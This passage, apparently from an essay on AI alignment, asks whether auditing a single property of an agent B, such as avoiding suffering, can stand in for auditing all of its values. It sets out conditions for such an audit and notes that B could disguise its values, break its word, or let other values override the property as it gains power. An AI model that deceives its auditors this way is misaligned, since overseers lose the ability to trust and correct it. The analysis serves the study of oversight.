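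Another candidate is whether B would avoid causing suffering. This could be enough for the animal welfarists in section 1, if suffering is the only thing that would make B's share worse than nothing to them. They could then let B do things they find pointless without knowing what those things are. It would not be enough for the deep ecologists, because B might replace all wild nature with a painless garden.

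A has to define the property before anyone can audit it. A and B may agree that animals can suffer but disagree about simulated animals or the copies of itself that B runs and deletes. B could sincerely believe that it causes no suffering and still fill its share with what A regards as suffering. A also has to decide whether B must only avoid causing suffering itself or must also prevent others from causing it on its share.

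An audit of one property can replace an audit of all values if three conditions hold. The property must rule out every outcome that would make the settlement worse for A than refusing it. A and B must be able to state the property precisely enough to test. And it must hold even when B's other values conflict with it, and as B learns and gains power. Auditing one property leaves A with fewer mechanisms to understand only if the rest of the network can't override that property. A still has to consider just as many situations, years and forms of disguise. If B breaks its word on a single input that matters, A loses as much as if it had misjudged all of B's values.
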